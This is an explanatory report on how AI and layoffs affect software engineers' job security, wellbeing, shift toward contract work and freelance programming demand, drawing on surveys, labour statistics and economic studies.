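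Engineers became less happy at work in 2026, although their attitudes to AI tools improved slightly. The share of respondents who were happy at work fell from 24.5% to 22.2%, while the share who were unhappy rose from 28.4% to 32.6%. This decline is hard to attribute to growing dislike of the tools, given the improved attitudes, but heavier workloads or a poor job market could have contributed.

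## How secure do engineers feel, and how well founded is the fear?

Some of the unhappiness at work may come from worry about losing the job. Job insecurity combines a worker's perceived risk of losing the job with how bad the loss would be. AI can make job loss worse without making it more likely.

### The chance of a loss and its cost

Suppose an engineer who earns $150,000 a year has a 10% chance of losing the job this year. If finding another at the same pay takes three months, losing the job would cost $37,500 in salary, so the expected cost is $3,750. If employers hire fewer people and the search takes nine months, the expected cost triples to $11,250, even though the engineer is no more likely to lose the job. The Copilot study suggests that AI could have this effect, because hiring fell at firms that adopted the tool but separations didn't clearly rise.

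The economist Francis Green examined how the two parts combine. Green (2009), in *Job Insecurity, Employability, Unemployment and Well-Being*, used the first seven years of a yearly Australian survey that began in 2001. Employees estimated their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months (p) and their chance of then finding one at least as good. If d is the chance of *not* finding one as good, Green's estimates for men imply that insecurity lowers life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, by:

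0.232p + 0.284pd + 0.119d

The first term is the harm from expecting to lose a job even if an equally good one is certain to follow. The second grows when both risks are high. The third applies even to people in safe jobs, who may feel stuck if they have nowhere else to go. Men in the survey put p at about 10% and d at about 37% on average. The other rows of this table are invented:

| Situation | Chance of losing the job (p) | Chance of not finding one as good (d) | Fall in life satisfaction |
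|---|---|---|---|
| Average employee | 10% | 37% | 0.08 |
| Layoffs double | 20% | 37% | 0.11 |
| Hiring slumps, layoffs stay the same | 10% | 80% | 0.14 |
| Both | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |

Here a hiring slump does more harm than a doubling of layoffs, but only because of the third term, and Green found no separate effect of this kind on mental health. Without that term, the slump would increase the harm by about a third, which is less than doubling layoffs would. With or without it, workers can feel less secure even when the number of layoffs hasn't changed.

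The effects are small at ordinary levels of risk but large at the extremes. Life satisfaction falls by 0.64 points for a man who is certain to lose his job and sees no chance of finding one as good, close to the 0.77 points for an unemployed man with no hope of a job. Green followed the same people from year to year, so fixed differences in personality can't explain the results. But the survey covered Australians in all occupations about two decades ago, so it is a better guide to how the two risks combine than to how strongly engineers feel them today.

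Green also describes an older theory, by Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt, that insecurity hurts people more when they depend heavily on their current job, for example because their skills don't transfer. An insurer may be reluctant to lay off an engineer who has spent 15 years on its claims system, but no other employer would pay as much for that knowledge. The engineer could be less likely than a colleague to lose the job and still have more to fear.

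### Confidence in one's own job, doubts about the market

Engineers are more confident about their own jobs than about the job market. For *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 people who work in software engineering in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Asked about the next five years, 62% disagreed that AI would replace their role and 21% agreed. Yet 54% expected the job market to shrink.

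Both expectations can be right. If the number of jobs falls by 20% over five years, most engineers can still keep theirs. A hiring freeze alone could shrink the market, and it would mainly hurt beginners. Few of them were in this survey. Of the 162 respondents who used AI at work, 82 had at least ten years' experience and only 35 had four years or less.

About 79% of respondents thought AI would redefine their role rather than replace it, and 84% thought they could learn the skills they would need. Engineers know which parts of their job an agent still gets wrong, but they probably learn about the wider market from headlines about layoffs. As a result, they may think the market is worse than it is, or be too confident that their own work is special.

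General overconfidence about keeping a job is a less likely explanation. In *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, Dickerson and Green compared workers' expectations with what later happened to them. On average, employees overestimated their chance of losing their job but underestimated how hard it would be to find another as good. If engineers make the same mistakes, they worry too much about being laid off and not enough about the difficulty of finding an equally good job.

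Giray and colleagues' two questions also don't cover the possibility that an engineer could lose a job that AI hasn't replaced. A firm can lay off engineers because it has lost a customer or wants the money for data centres. This may be why about four in ten technology workers in Segal and Rachitsky's 2026 survey feared losing their jobs, roughly twice the share in Giray and colleagues' survey who expected AI to replace their role. However, the two samples are very different, and more employers had begun to blame layoffs on AI by 2026.

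Other surveys from before 2026 found similar confidence. Giray and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 64% of developers in 2025 did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. They also cite a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 19% of software professionals thought their jobs were under threat. More than 80% of executives in one survey expected technology companies to hire fewer people within two years, but employers in a World Economic Forum survey listed software developers among the fastest-growing jobs up to 2030.

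Workers in general sound less secure, partly because surveys ask them a different question. *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe* (Zillman, 2026) reports a 2025 survey by the payroll firm ADP of 39,000 workers in 36 countries. Fewer than a quarter felt confident that their job was safe from elimination, compared with 30% of those whose work is to create something new, as many engineers do. The other 70% didn't necessarily expect to lose their jobs, because someone who isn't confident that a job is safe may still think it will probably last.

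Zillman also cites surveys by the consultancy Mercer in which the share of employees worried about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. Some of them fear that their whole occupation will disappear. That would be much worse than an ordinary layoff, after which an engineer can usually look for the same job at another company.

### Six kinds of career worry

By mid-2026 many software professionals could name particular worries about their careers. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, studied technostress, the strain of using and adapting to technology. They collected written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, 102 of them developers or engineers, and grouped the answers about careers into six worries and one positive theme:

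| Theme | People | Share of the 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Software careers may no longer be viable | 55 | 45% |
| The developer's role is changing | 36 | 30% |
| Developers must keep adapting and repositioning themselves | 31 | 26% |
| Employers expect more | 25 | 21% |
| Expertise may lose its value or be hard to build | 24 | 20% |
| It is harder to enter the profession and move up | 21 | 17% |
| AI is an opportunity rather than a threat | 29 | 24% |

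One answer could fit several themes, so the numbers add up to more than 121. The first theme combines both parts of job insecurity, fear of layoffs and fear of not finding work. One participant was anxious about "landing the next job because of the lack of positions", which is a worry about how bad losing a job would be rather than how likely it is.

The second theme is the fear of keeping a job but losing what made it worth having. One person feared that programming would turn into "just reviewing AI code all day". According to Choonara (2019), researchers call this job status insecurity to distinguish it from worry about losing the job itself. Engineers can feel it even at a company that has never laid anyone off.

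These counts are a poor guide to how common each worry is. Participants were answering a question about how, "if at all", AI had created "concerns, uncertainty, or pressure", which encouraged them to mention worries. Most came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for surveys, and only 14 worked in the United States. Of the 121 participants, 75 had five years' experience or less. Their inexperience could explain why they sound more worried than the people Giray and colleagues surveyed, but so could the later date and the different question.

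### The people who keep their jobs

Layoffs can make work worse for people who keep their jobs. One participant in the technostress study described "having to take over data science work" after layoffs the participant blamed on AI. Nickelsburg's *From coder to shuttle driver* (2026), a report for the public radio station KUOW, describes Derek Tellin, a systems administrator in Seattle whose three teammates were laid off after a private equity firm bought the company. His employer demoted him and expected him to pick up their work.

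Layoffs also weaken the belief that good work protects a job. Russell Ollie, a data analyst who lost his job at Microsoft in 2025, told Nickelsburg that he had seen teammates lose theirs too. He had expected employees who performed well and were good teammates to stay, but he could see no logic in the cuts.

Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven, told Zillman that employees tend to withdraw when an employer breaks this unwritten bargain. He rejects the idea that frightened employees work harder: "Insecurity leads to lower performance." Mindy Shoss, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, has found that people who fear for their jobs prefer to avoid risks. They may also try to look busy by talking more in meetings or sending more messages.

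De Souza Santos and colleagues describe "tokenmaxxing", in which engineers use AI more visibly to appear productive or in line with what the company wants. This could be sensible when managers watch AI use while deciding whom to keep, but it wastes money and time. De Witte and Shoss's findings are about workers in general and may not apply equally to engineers, but they give employers that want their engineers to experiment with AI a reason not to frighten them.

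### Job hugging

"Job hugging" means staying in a job one would rather leave because leaving feels too risky. Tellin was tempted to take severance pay after his demotion, but he stayed because he had no other job to go to. He had applied for 180 jobs and had one interview in three months. When he lost a job in 2018, he found another in about four months and "had interviews all the time".

Daniel DePaolo took the risk that Tellin avoided. A software engineer for 20 years, he worked on the Sports Illustrated website until he was laid off. He joined a startup within a few months, but it laid him off after half a year. His next search took longer and led to a job that burned him out, so he resigned. After about seven months without finding another technology job, he began driving a private shuttle bus for Microsoft employees. He said "maybe not" when asked whether he would resign again.

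Nickelsburg doesn't report that AI caused either of DePaolo's layoffs, and DePaolo left his last engineering job by choice. The biggest change for him was the difficulty of finding another job, which had never been a problem earlier in his career. His decision to resign fits Dickerson and Green's finding that workers underestimate how hard it is to find another job.

Job hugging also makes it harder for other people to find work. If Tellin left, his employer might have to advertise his post, and whoever took it might leave another post open. When thousands of people stay put, these chains of vacancies don't start. Applicants then find fewer openings, which gives employees another reason to stay. A hiring slump can therefore continue after the interest rates or AI forecasts that started it have changed.

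The examples of Tellin and DePaolo show how this happens, but not how many engineers are in the same position. Tellin is a systems administrator, not a software engineer, and both men live in Seattle, where about 9,000 technology workers lost their jobs in the year to March 2026. Low resignation rates could reflect job hugging, but some people stay because they like their jobs.

### Are engineers afraid of AI or of layoffs?

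Neither survey of software professionals separates fear of AI from fear of layoffs. Giray and colleagues asked what people expected AI to do, and de Souza Santos and colleagues asked how AI had affected people's worries. A respondent made anxious by layoffs at a friend's company might give the same answer as one who had watched an AI agent finish a day's work in ten minutes.

The two fears are also hard to separate in principle. Melody Wilding, who coaches many technology executives, told Zillman that her clients' worries seem to jump "when big companies make layoff announcements". When a company also blames AI, its announcement can raise both fears at once. AI washing can therefore make employees more afraid of AI even if AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

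Older research gives some idea of how layoffs and AI might each contribute to engineers' insecurity. Using British data, Choonara distinguishes acute insecurity, a realistic fear of losing one's job that rises and falls with redundancies, from a more general insecurity. The general kind depends on the state of the economy and how hard people have to work, among other things. On this account, layoffs would raise acute insecurity, while AI could raise the general kind through tighter deadlines and heavier workloads, even at firms that cut nobody. This is plausible, but the data predate generative AI.

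A better test would repeatedly survey the same engineers at firms that had only introduced coding agents, only laid people off, done both, or done neither. Researchers could ask, as Green's survey did, for the percentage chance of losing the job and of finding another as good. If layoffs mainly changed the first answer and agents the second, researchers could tell the two effects apart. The comparison would still miss some of the fear, because engineers at all these firms read the same news.

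### How likely is a layoff?

Most engineers who fear a layoff in the coming year will not be laid off. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), a US survey from that January, about 1.4 million people reported losing a job in professional and related occupations between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed, moved, lacked work or abolished their post. About 41 million people worked or sought work in those occupations in 2025, so the risk was roughly 1.1% a year. The survey doesn't list computer occupations separately, and the rate for software engineers was probably higher after several years of technology layoffs. Even at three times the average rate, about 97 in 100 engineers would go a year without losing their job this way.

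Workers overall are too pessimistic about losing their jobs, but those who think they are at high risk are much more likely than others to lose them, according to IZA World of Labor, a site that summarises economic research. An engineer whose product is losing money, or whose manager has stopped discussing next year's plans, may have good reason to be afraid.

Unemployment among software developers is fairly low, but not compared with similar occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives these rates:

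| Occupation | Unemployment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mechanical engineers | 1.3% |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.0% |
| Computer programmers | 2.2% |
| All professional and related occupations | 2.6% |
| Software developers | 3.3% |
| All workers | 4.3% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 7.1% |
| Web developers | 10.6% |

The rates for testers and web developers are uncertain because each group has fewer than 80,000 people and the survey reaches only a few of them. The rate for software developers is easier to measure because there are 2.3 million of them.

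The market for technology workers seems to have improved since then. CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring* reported 4% unemployment in November 2025 across technology occupations, which include support staff and network engineers as well as developers. By July 2026 the rate was 2.8%, according to CBINews (2026), which cited CompTIA's analysis of official data. CompTIA (2026) found that employers' demand for technology workers reached a three-year high in September, and CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported that hiring activity in December was still well above the previous year's level. CompTIA sells technology training and certificates, so it benefits when people think the field has a future, but the unemployment rates come from the government. Unemployment among all US workers was 4% in November 2026, AP reported.

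A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up on the profession. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so DePaolo would have counted as an unemployed software developer during his search. Once he began driving the shuttle, he counted as an employed driver, which lowered the unemployment rate for developers. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation's rate.

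Across the field, some people probably also moved to other kinds of work or stopped looking for a job in July 2026, unless that month's survey figures were just noise. The number of people working in technology occupations fell by about 26,000, yet their unemployment rate also fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.8%. CBINews took this to mean that people who had lost jobs were quickly finding new ones, but if they had found technology jobs, employment in those occupations should not have fallen.

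### What happens after a layoff

Of the 3.3 million Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, two thirds were working again by January 2026. The share was almost the same two years earlier. These are the groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that come closest to software engineers:

| Occupation or industry of the lost job | Working | Unemployed | Not looking for work |
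|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Professional and related occupations | 65.1% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Information industry | 76.8% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| Professional and technical services industry | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |

The last two rows point in opposite directions, and both include software companies. The information industry covers software publishers along with newspapers and film studios. Professional and technical services include firms that build systems for clients, as well as law firms and consultancies. Engineers' prospects could therefore be better or worse than average.

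Some people in the table had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, so the share who eventually find work must be higher. Professionals who had been in the lost job for less than three years did better than those with longer service, and about 77% of them were working again, going by the Bureau's totals. This fits the idea that long service brings skills that other employers don't value. But people with longer service also tend to be older, and older workers in every field take longer to find a job. Of those aged 55 to 64, 57% were working again, compared with 73% of those aged 25 to 54.

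People who found new jobs were less likely to match their old pay than those who had lost jobs a few years earlier. Of those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the January 2024 survey. More than a quarter earned at least 20% less. These figures cover all occupations and exclude people who were still unemployed, had gone part-time or were self-employed.

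Comparing an engineer's new pay with their old pay also understates the loss, because it leaves out the rises they would have had in the old job. Suppose an engineer lost a $150,000 job in January 2023 and would otherwise have had a 3% rise each year. By January 2026 the old job would have paid about $164,000. An engineer who has found another job at $150,000 counts as having lost nothing, but is nearly $14,000 a year worse off. If future rises are percentages of current pay, the gap will grow unless the engineer gets a promotion or a better offer. Engineers therefore have more reason to fear the next job search than to fear losing their job this year.

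## Are engineers moving into contract work because of AI?

No dataset shows that AI has moved engineers from permanent jobs into contract work, but there is some evidence of two ways this could be happening. Engineers who can't find a permanent job may take a contract instead, and employers may offer more contracts because AI is changing the work so quickly that they can't tell what skills they will need in two years.

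### Taking a contract because nothing else is available

Russell Ollie, the data analyst who lost his job at Microsoft in 2025 after about ten months there, then took a contract job at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The Microsoft layoff was his third since 2018. He had also taken contract work after losing a job at the software company Zapier. "Nothing else was available, so I took the contract," he told Nickelsburg. He prefers permanent jobs for their stability and benefits, and CoreWeave has promised to make him a permanent employee.

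Ollie's case shows how a layoff can lead to a contract, but he worked in recruitment, not software engineering, at both Microsoft and CoreWeave. Nickelsburg doesn't report that he lost his job at Microsoft because of AI. AI may have had more to do with the contract, since CoreWeave's business depends on demand for AI.

Older research suggests that many unemployed people move into contract work. Katz and Krueger (2016), in *The Role of Unemployment in the Rise in Alternative Work Arrangements*, followed 13,387 American workers from February 2004 to February 2005. About 10% were in "alternative work" in 2005, meaning freelancing and other independent contracting, on-call work, or jobs through temp agencies or contract firms. People who had been unemployed a year earlier were 12 percentage points more likely to be in such work than people with similar education and experience who had not.

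A second sample, followed from 2013 to 2015, gave a difference of 17 points. Only about 50 people in that sample had been unemployed, so the true difference could be from about 4 to 31 points. Both samples cover all occupations.

Unemployment clearly led to more independent contracting, on-call work and temp work, but not to more jobs with contract firms, which supply staff to work at a client's site. This matters for engineers because contract firms are about twice as common in computing as in the economy as a whole. But they employ so few people overall that the study could easily have missed an effect.

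Even a large wave of layoffs would add few contract engineers in this way. Suppose AI led employers to lay off an extra 50,000 of the 2.3 million software developers in the United States. If being laid off made each of them 12 percentage points more likely to end up in alternative work, 6,000 more people would be doing it, or about 0.3% of the profession. In a similar calculation for the whole economy, Katz and Krueger used their highest estimate and found that the rise in unemployment between the decade to 2005 and the decade to 2015 would have increased alternative work's share of jobs by only 0.4 percentage points.

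This calculation leaves out graduates who take a contract because they can't get a first permanent job. It also doesn't show how many people are unhappy with contract work. In July 2023, 8% of independent contractors in all occupations would have preferred a traditional job, compared with 28% of temp agency workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024). Among people in temporary jobs of any kind, 45% would have preferred a permanent one.

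### When a contract is cheaper for the employer

Megan Slabinski, a regional president at the staffing firm Robert Half, told Nickelsburg that more people who used to have permanent jobs were considering consulting. She said there were more "companies looking to increase and shift full-time headcount to contract headcount". She attributed this to AI because the skills a company needs for a project today may not be the ones it needs from a permanent employee in a year or two.

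Robert Half earns money when companies use contractors, so it gains from telling employers that contracts make sense. Slabinski is well placed to notice a change because she sees what clients ask for, but she gave no figures. Her argument was about new kinds of work in AI, data and cloud computing, and it applies less well to an engineer who maintains an insurer's claims system.

A simple example shows when her argument holds. Suppose a permanent engineer costs $15,000 a month, a contractor costs 30% more, or $19,500, and the company spends $60,000 on hiring and severance for each permanent employee. The contractor costs an extra $4,500 a month but saves the $60,000, so the two cost the same after:

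60,000 / 4,500 = 13.3 months

| How long the work lasts | Permanent engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $150,000 | $117,000 |
| 12 months | $240,000 | $234,000 |
| 24 months | $420,000 | $468,000 |
| 36 months | $600,000 | $702,000 |

A contractor is cheaper than an employee for work that lasts less than about 13 months. AI can therefore lead managers to prefer contractors just by making them expect shorter projects.

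Uncertainty has a separate effect. Suppose the company needs an engineer to build and run the software that connects its customer records to an AI model. The work could last three years, or a new product could make it unnecessary after six months. The company could also start with a contractor and hire a permanent engineer later if the work continues:

| Choice | Cost if the work ends after 6 months | Cost if it lasts 36 months |
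|---|---|---|
| Permanent engineer from the start | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Contractor throughout | $117,000 | $702,000 |
| Contractor for 6 months, then a permanent engineer | $117,000 | $627,000 |

Using a contractor throughout is cheaper on average only if the chance of the work ending early is above 76%. If the company can switch to an employee after six months, starting with a contractor is better once that chance is above 45%. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a much stronger reason to start with a short contract than to rely on contractors for years.

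It can also make contract-to-hire attractive. If hiring the contractor permanently saved half of the $60,000, starting with a contract would cost $597,000 over three years, slightly less than hiring a permanent engineer from the start. The company would then save money whether or not the work lasted. But an agency may charge a fee when its client hires the contractor, and good engineers with other offers may refuse a trial.

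The example also assumes the company will hire someone. A manager who expects agents to take over the work soon may give it to existing staff instead, and firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical workers.

### Why AI could reduce contract work

Hiring a contractor for a short time is cheap partly because ending the contract costs little. When money is tight, a company can stop paying the hypothetical contractor's $19,500 a month almost immediately, without paying severance. Nickelsburg describes people who work for Microsoft through outside firms as "often the first to go in a layoff".

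One of them was Brett Burden, who handled crisis communication for Microsoft. He lost that contract after the pandemic began, spent a year looking for work and found another contract at Microsoft, then lost that one in the 2023 layoffs. He had no degree and was competing with people who had several years' experience. He began training to install heating and cooling systems and now earns more than he did in technology. Like Justin Kirkwood, the project manager who worked for a vendor at Meta, Burden was not an engineer. AI caused very few layoffs in 2023, so his case is evidence only that contractors are vulnerable in a downturn.

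National data also suggest that companies cut agency staff in downturns. Katz and Krueger found that between 1990 and 2015, temp agencies' share of employment fell by about 0.12 percentage points for each one-point rise in the unemployment rate, while the share of workers reporting self-employment income to the tax authorities rose by about 0.1 points. Both effects are small. The difference makes sense, because an agency can place people only when clients want them, but a laid-off engineer can become self-employed and then look for clients.

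AI may also be best at the work that companies find easiest to contract out. A contract usually has to describe the result in advance, for example "move these 200 reports from the old database to the new one and check that the totals match". An engineer could give a coding agent almost the same description. Katz and Krueger thought that technology had encouraged contracting by making work easier to standardise, but work that is standard enough for an outsider may now be standard enough for an agent. This would hurt contractors who deliver defined pieces of work more than those who join a team and help decide what it should build.

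Contractors also need time to learn a company's systems. If this takes two months and the company uses a new contractor every six months for three years, the six contractors would spend a total of one year learning, at a cost of $234,000, compared with two months and $30,000 for a permanent engineer. Knowledge of a company's systems matters more when agents write most of the code, because more of the engineer's job is knowing what the code must not break. The Copilot study fits this idea, since only outside hiring of experienced software engineers clearly fell.

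### Could AI make companies smaller?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people because managing them can be cheaper than buying the same work from outsiders. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and check the result. If AI makes these steps cheaper, then in theory companies would buy more work from outside and employ fewer people.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) models this as a company with a small core that turns a request into tasks, passes them to specialised outside suppliers and checks the results. In the past, adding suppliers could create a lot of work because each supplier's software might have to connect to every other's. Ten suppliers can have 45 connections, and 20 can have 190. If they all use one shared standard, each needs only one connection, so 20 suppliers need 20.

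The company still has to check the work. In the model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is:

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first part is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. If the company can reuse its tests, γ is below 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results fit together, where q is the fraction of suppliers whose work depends on one another's. b and d set the cost of each kind of check. With γ at 0.5, going from 4 suppliers to 16 doubles the first part but multiplies the second by 16.

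In the model, therefore, outside suppliers are the better choice only when q is low. A company could easily use several suppliers to research customers or draft marketing emails, because a person can review each result by itself. A bank's payment system is poorly suited to this because one supplier's mistake can make everyone else's records wrong. Much software engineering is more like the payment system than the emails, although a small self-contained program may not be.

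Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI can also make it cheaper to manage people inside a company, which would let companies grow. They expect companies to use outside specialists rather than employees where knowledge changes quickly, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients. That is plausible, but they assume it in their model rather than measure it. Both founded a company that builds software for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

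Even if they are right, engineers won't necessarily become contractors. Most of the outside suppliers in the model are AI services. An engineer might leave a large company for a permanent job at the small firm that runs one of these services, or the service might do the work with very few engineers.

The theory predicts that adding a supplier should take about the same amount of work however many suppliers a company already has, and that the cost of coordination per task should not rise much as suppliers are added. Companies' records could be used to test both predictions. Klein and Wieczorek suggest measuring the hours engineers spend connecting suppliers, and comparing companies that use shared standards with companies that build each connection separately. So far they have only early signs, such as how quickly developers can connect new tools to AI models through a common standard.

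To find out what happens to engineers, researchers would also need data on each company's spending on contractors and outside suppliers. They could then compare companies that adopted coding agents earlier and later for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans, as the Copilot study did with contract reviews. If AI shrinks companies as the theory predicts, early adopters should cut permanent staff and spend more on outside work. If they cut both, AI is replacing labour rather than moving it to contractors and suppliers.

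### What official surveys show

The main official source on contract work in the United States is a set of questions that the government occasionally adds to its monthly household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) gives the results for all workers back to 1995. Detailed tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) give separate figures for computer and mathematical occupations, which include support staff and data specialists as well as software engineers.

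| Share of workers, by main job | All, 1995 | All, 2005 | All, 2017 | All, 2023 | Computer and mathematical, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors and freelancers | 6.7% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| On-call workers | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Temp agency workers | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Contract firm workers | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| People in temporary jobs (overlaps with the rows above) | 4.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

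Contract work hardly grew in almost three decades, and in a July 2023 survey about 94% of people in computing had traditional jobs. That survey took place eight months after ChatGPT came out and well before coding agents spread, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring AI's effect but can't show the effect itself.

The government asked the questions again in May 2025 and planned another round for July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026). As of July 2026, however, the latest edition of the bureau's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's archive still covered July 2023.

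New results may not settle the question, because the sample of computing workers is small. The Bureau expected about 48,000 responses in 2026. If the mix of jobs is the same as in 2023, roughly 2,000 would come from people in computing, and only about 120 of those would be in alternative work. With a sample that size, the share in alternative work could differ by about 1.5 percentage points between two surveys by chance alone. The survey couldn't reliably detect a rise from 6% to 7%, though a rise of that size would be important to engineers.

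The definitions also leave out some contract engineers. A person counts as a contract firm worker only if they usually have one customer and usually work at that customer's site. An engineer on a vendor's payroll who works for a single client from home would usually count as having a traditional job. If remote work has become more common among such engineers, the survey could show a fall in contracting that didn't happen.

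The table also covers only main jobs, so it excludes weekend client work by an engineer with a permanent job. Tax records include income from such work, which may be one reason they show faster growth. The share of workers reporting self-employment income rose from 8.7% in 1979 to 16.5% in 2014.

Estimates of contract work depend heavily on who is counting and how. Katz and Krueger's own survey put alternative work at 15.8% of jobs in 2015, while the official survey put it at 10.7% in 2005 and about 10% in 2017, when it was next run. In *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), Katz and Krueger compared the sources and concluded that the rise had probably been modest. Some industry figures are far higher. CMM's *Contract Work Expands in Contrast to Decrease in Payroll Employment* (2025) puts about 40% of the workforce outside ordinary payrolls. A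 figure that large must include far more kinds of work than the official survey does, so the gap between the two figures does not show growth.

### What staffing firms' sales show

More recent figures from staffing firms show a weak recovery so far. *IT Staff Augmentation Market Outlook 2026* (Ardell, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Staffing Industry Analysts that IT staffing revenue in the United States will rise 1% to $37.7 billion in 2026, after falling for three years. Ardell co-founded a company that supplies IT contractors and admits he has an interest in a healthy market. He also warns that many published reports make the market look about ten times bigger.

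Staffing revenue in all fields fell 14%, 12% and 3% in the three years before 2026, according to the same research firm's figures in Full Scale's *The 2026 State of IT Staffing*. Even if revenue grows 1% in 2026, as forecast, it would still be about 26% below its level before the decline.

IT staffing revenue fell for three years, which suggests that companies have not been replacing large numbers of permanent engineers with agency contractors since 2022. Contractors could still have become a larger share of new recruits, because hiring of permanent engineers also fell steeply. Revenue is also only a rough guide to the number of contractors. For example, if staffing firms raised their rates by 3% and their revenue grew by 1%, they sold about 2% fewer hours. Their figures also exclude freelancers who deal directly with clients.

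Fewer resignations may explain part of the weakness. TechServe Alliance, the industry's trade association, reports in *The IT Engineering Staffing Market in Early 2026* that fewer people were changing jobs. Staffing firms get much of their business when people leave and employers need cover, so workers staying in their jobs can reduce contract work as well as permanent vacancies.

Results also vary widely between staffing firms. In 2025, revenue fell 1.5% at the typical firm in TechServe Alliance's data, but the middle half of firms ranged from an 8.8% fall to an 8.8% rise. At Kforce, which specialises in technology staff, revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 4.5% higher than a year earlier, and both client orders and new assignments were up 18%, according to StockStory's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Kforce's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Kforce's managers credited broad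 demand for flexible staff and consulting. Kforce's growth is the best sign that employers want more contractors, but demand for all kinds of technology workers was also recovering by then.

Job postings could show whether contracts are replacing permanent jobs, but Indeed's public index of software postings doesn't separate the two. Even a rising contract share wouldn't necessarily mean that employers were offering more contract work. If permanent postings fell from 800 to 600 while contract postings stayed at 200, the contract share would rise from 20% to 25%.

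Data on contractors' pay would help explain any increase in their numbers. If laid-off engineers are crowding into contract work, pay should fall as their numbers rise. If employers want more contractors because they are unsure what skills they will need, pay and numbers should rise together. Kforce's orders fit the second explanation better, but they come from one company and don't include its engineers' pay.

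## What has AI done to freelance programming?

Official surveys of contract work come out years apart, but online freelance platforms can show a change in demand within weeks. On sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, a client posts a job, freelancers from around the world apply, and the client chooses one and pays through the site.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that clients on one large freelance platform expected about half of their projects to take three weeks or less. A client who has posted a $300 job every month can stop without giving notice or paying severance, while a company that wants fewer permanent engineers has to lay people off or wait for them to leave. Researchers can see each freelance posting and often its price.

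Evidence from freelance platforms is less useful for judging the whole profession, because few US computing workers are independent contractors. Platform freelancers also compete with people in many other countries, often for work that a client can describe in a paragraph.

### The first year after ChatGPT

Early studies of freelance programming reached opposite conclusions. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found a large fall in demand. It used 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs, which the researchers considered easy to automate, had fallen 21% relative to posts for jobs that need more manual skill. Posts for software and web development alone fell by about 21%, compared with 30% for writing and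 10% for engineering, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

Teutloff and colleagues covered a similar period but grouped more than 3 million postings into 116 types by the skills clients asked for. They then used an AI model and their own judgement to put each type into one of three categories. Work was "substitutable" if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert. It was "complementary" if it still needed an expert but the model could at least halve the expert's time. Everything else was "unaffected". Writing and translation were mostly substitutable, while programming was mostly complementary.

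Postings for substitutable work fell by about 24% relative to unaffected work. Postings for complementary work showed no clear change overall, but categories differed widely. Postings for AI chatbot work nearly tripled, and those for machine learning rose by about a quarter. Among programming jobs, postings fell most for work involving JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the main languages for building websites.

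Beginners did worse than experienced freelancers in complementary work, but only in relative terms. Postings offering to hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply fell about 15% relative to similar postings in unaffected work. The study's estimates imply that these novice postings still grew by about 14% after ChatGPT came out, roughly as fast as postings for the most experienced freelancers, while novice postings in unaffected work grew by about 34%.

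In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) report that web developers gained from ChatGPT. The researchers tracked individual freelancers and matched web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings. After ChatGPT's release, the developers took on 6.4% more jobs relative to the designers, and their estimated earnings rose about 66%.

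The 6.4% rise in jobs is a better guide than the 66% rise in earnings, which doesn't describe a typical developer's income. Web developers in the data took on no web development jobs in about four months out of five, and the study measured earnings on a logarithmic scale, which makes a move from no work to one small job look enormous. Estimates of this kind also depend on the unit of money, so counting in cents instead of dollars would probably have shown earnings more than doubling.

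| Study | Work covered | Compared with | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for software and web development | Posts for manual-intensive work | July 2021 to July 2023 | About 21% lower |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for complementary work, including most programming | Posts for unaffected work | September 2021 to August 2023 | No clear change |
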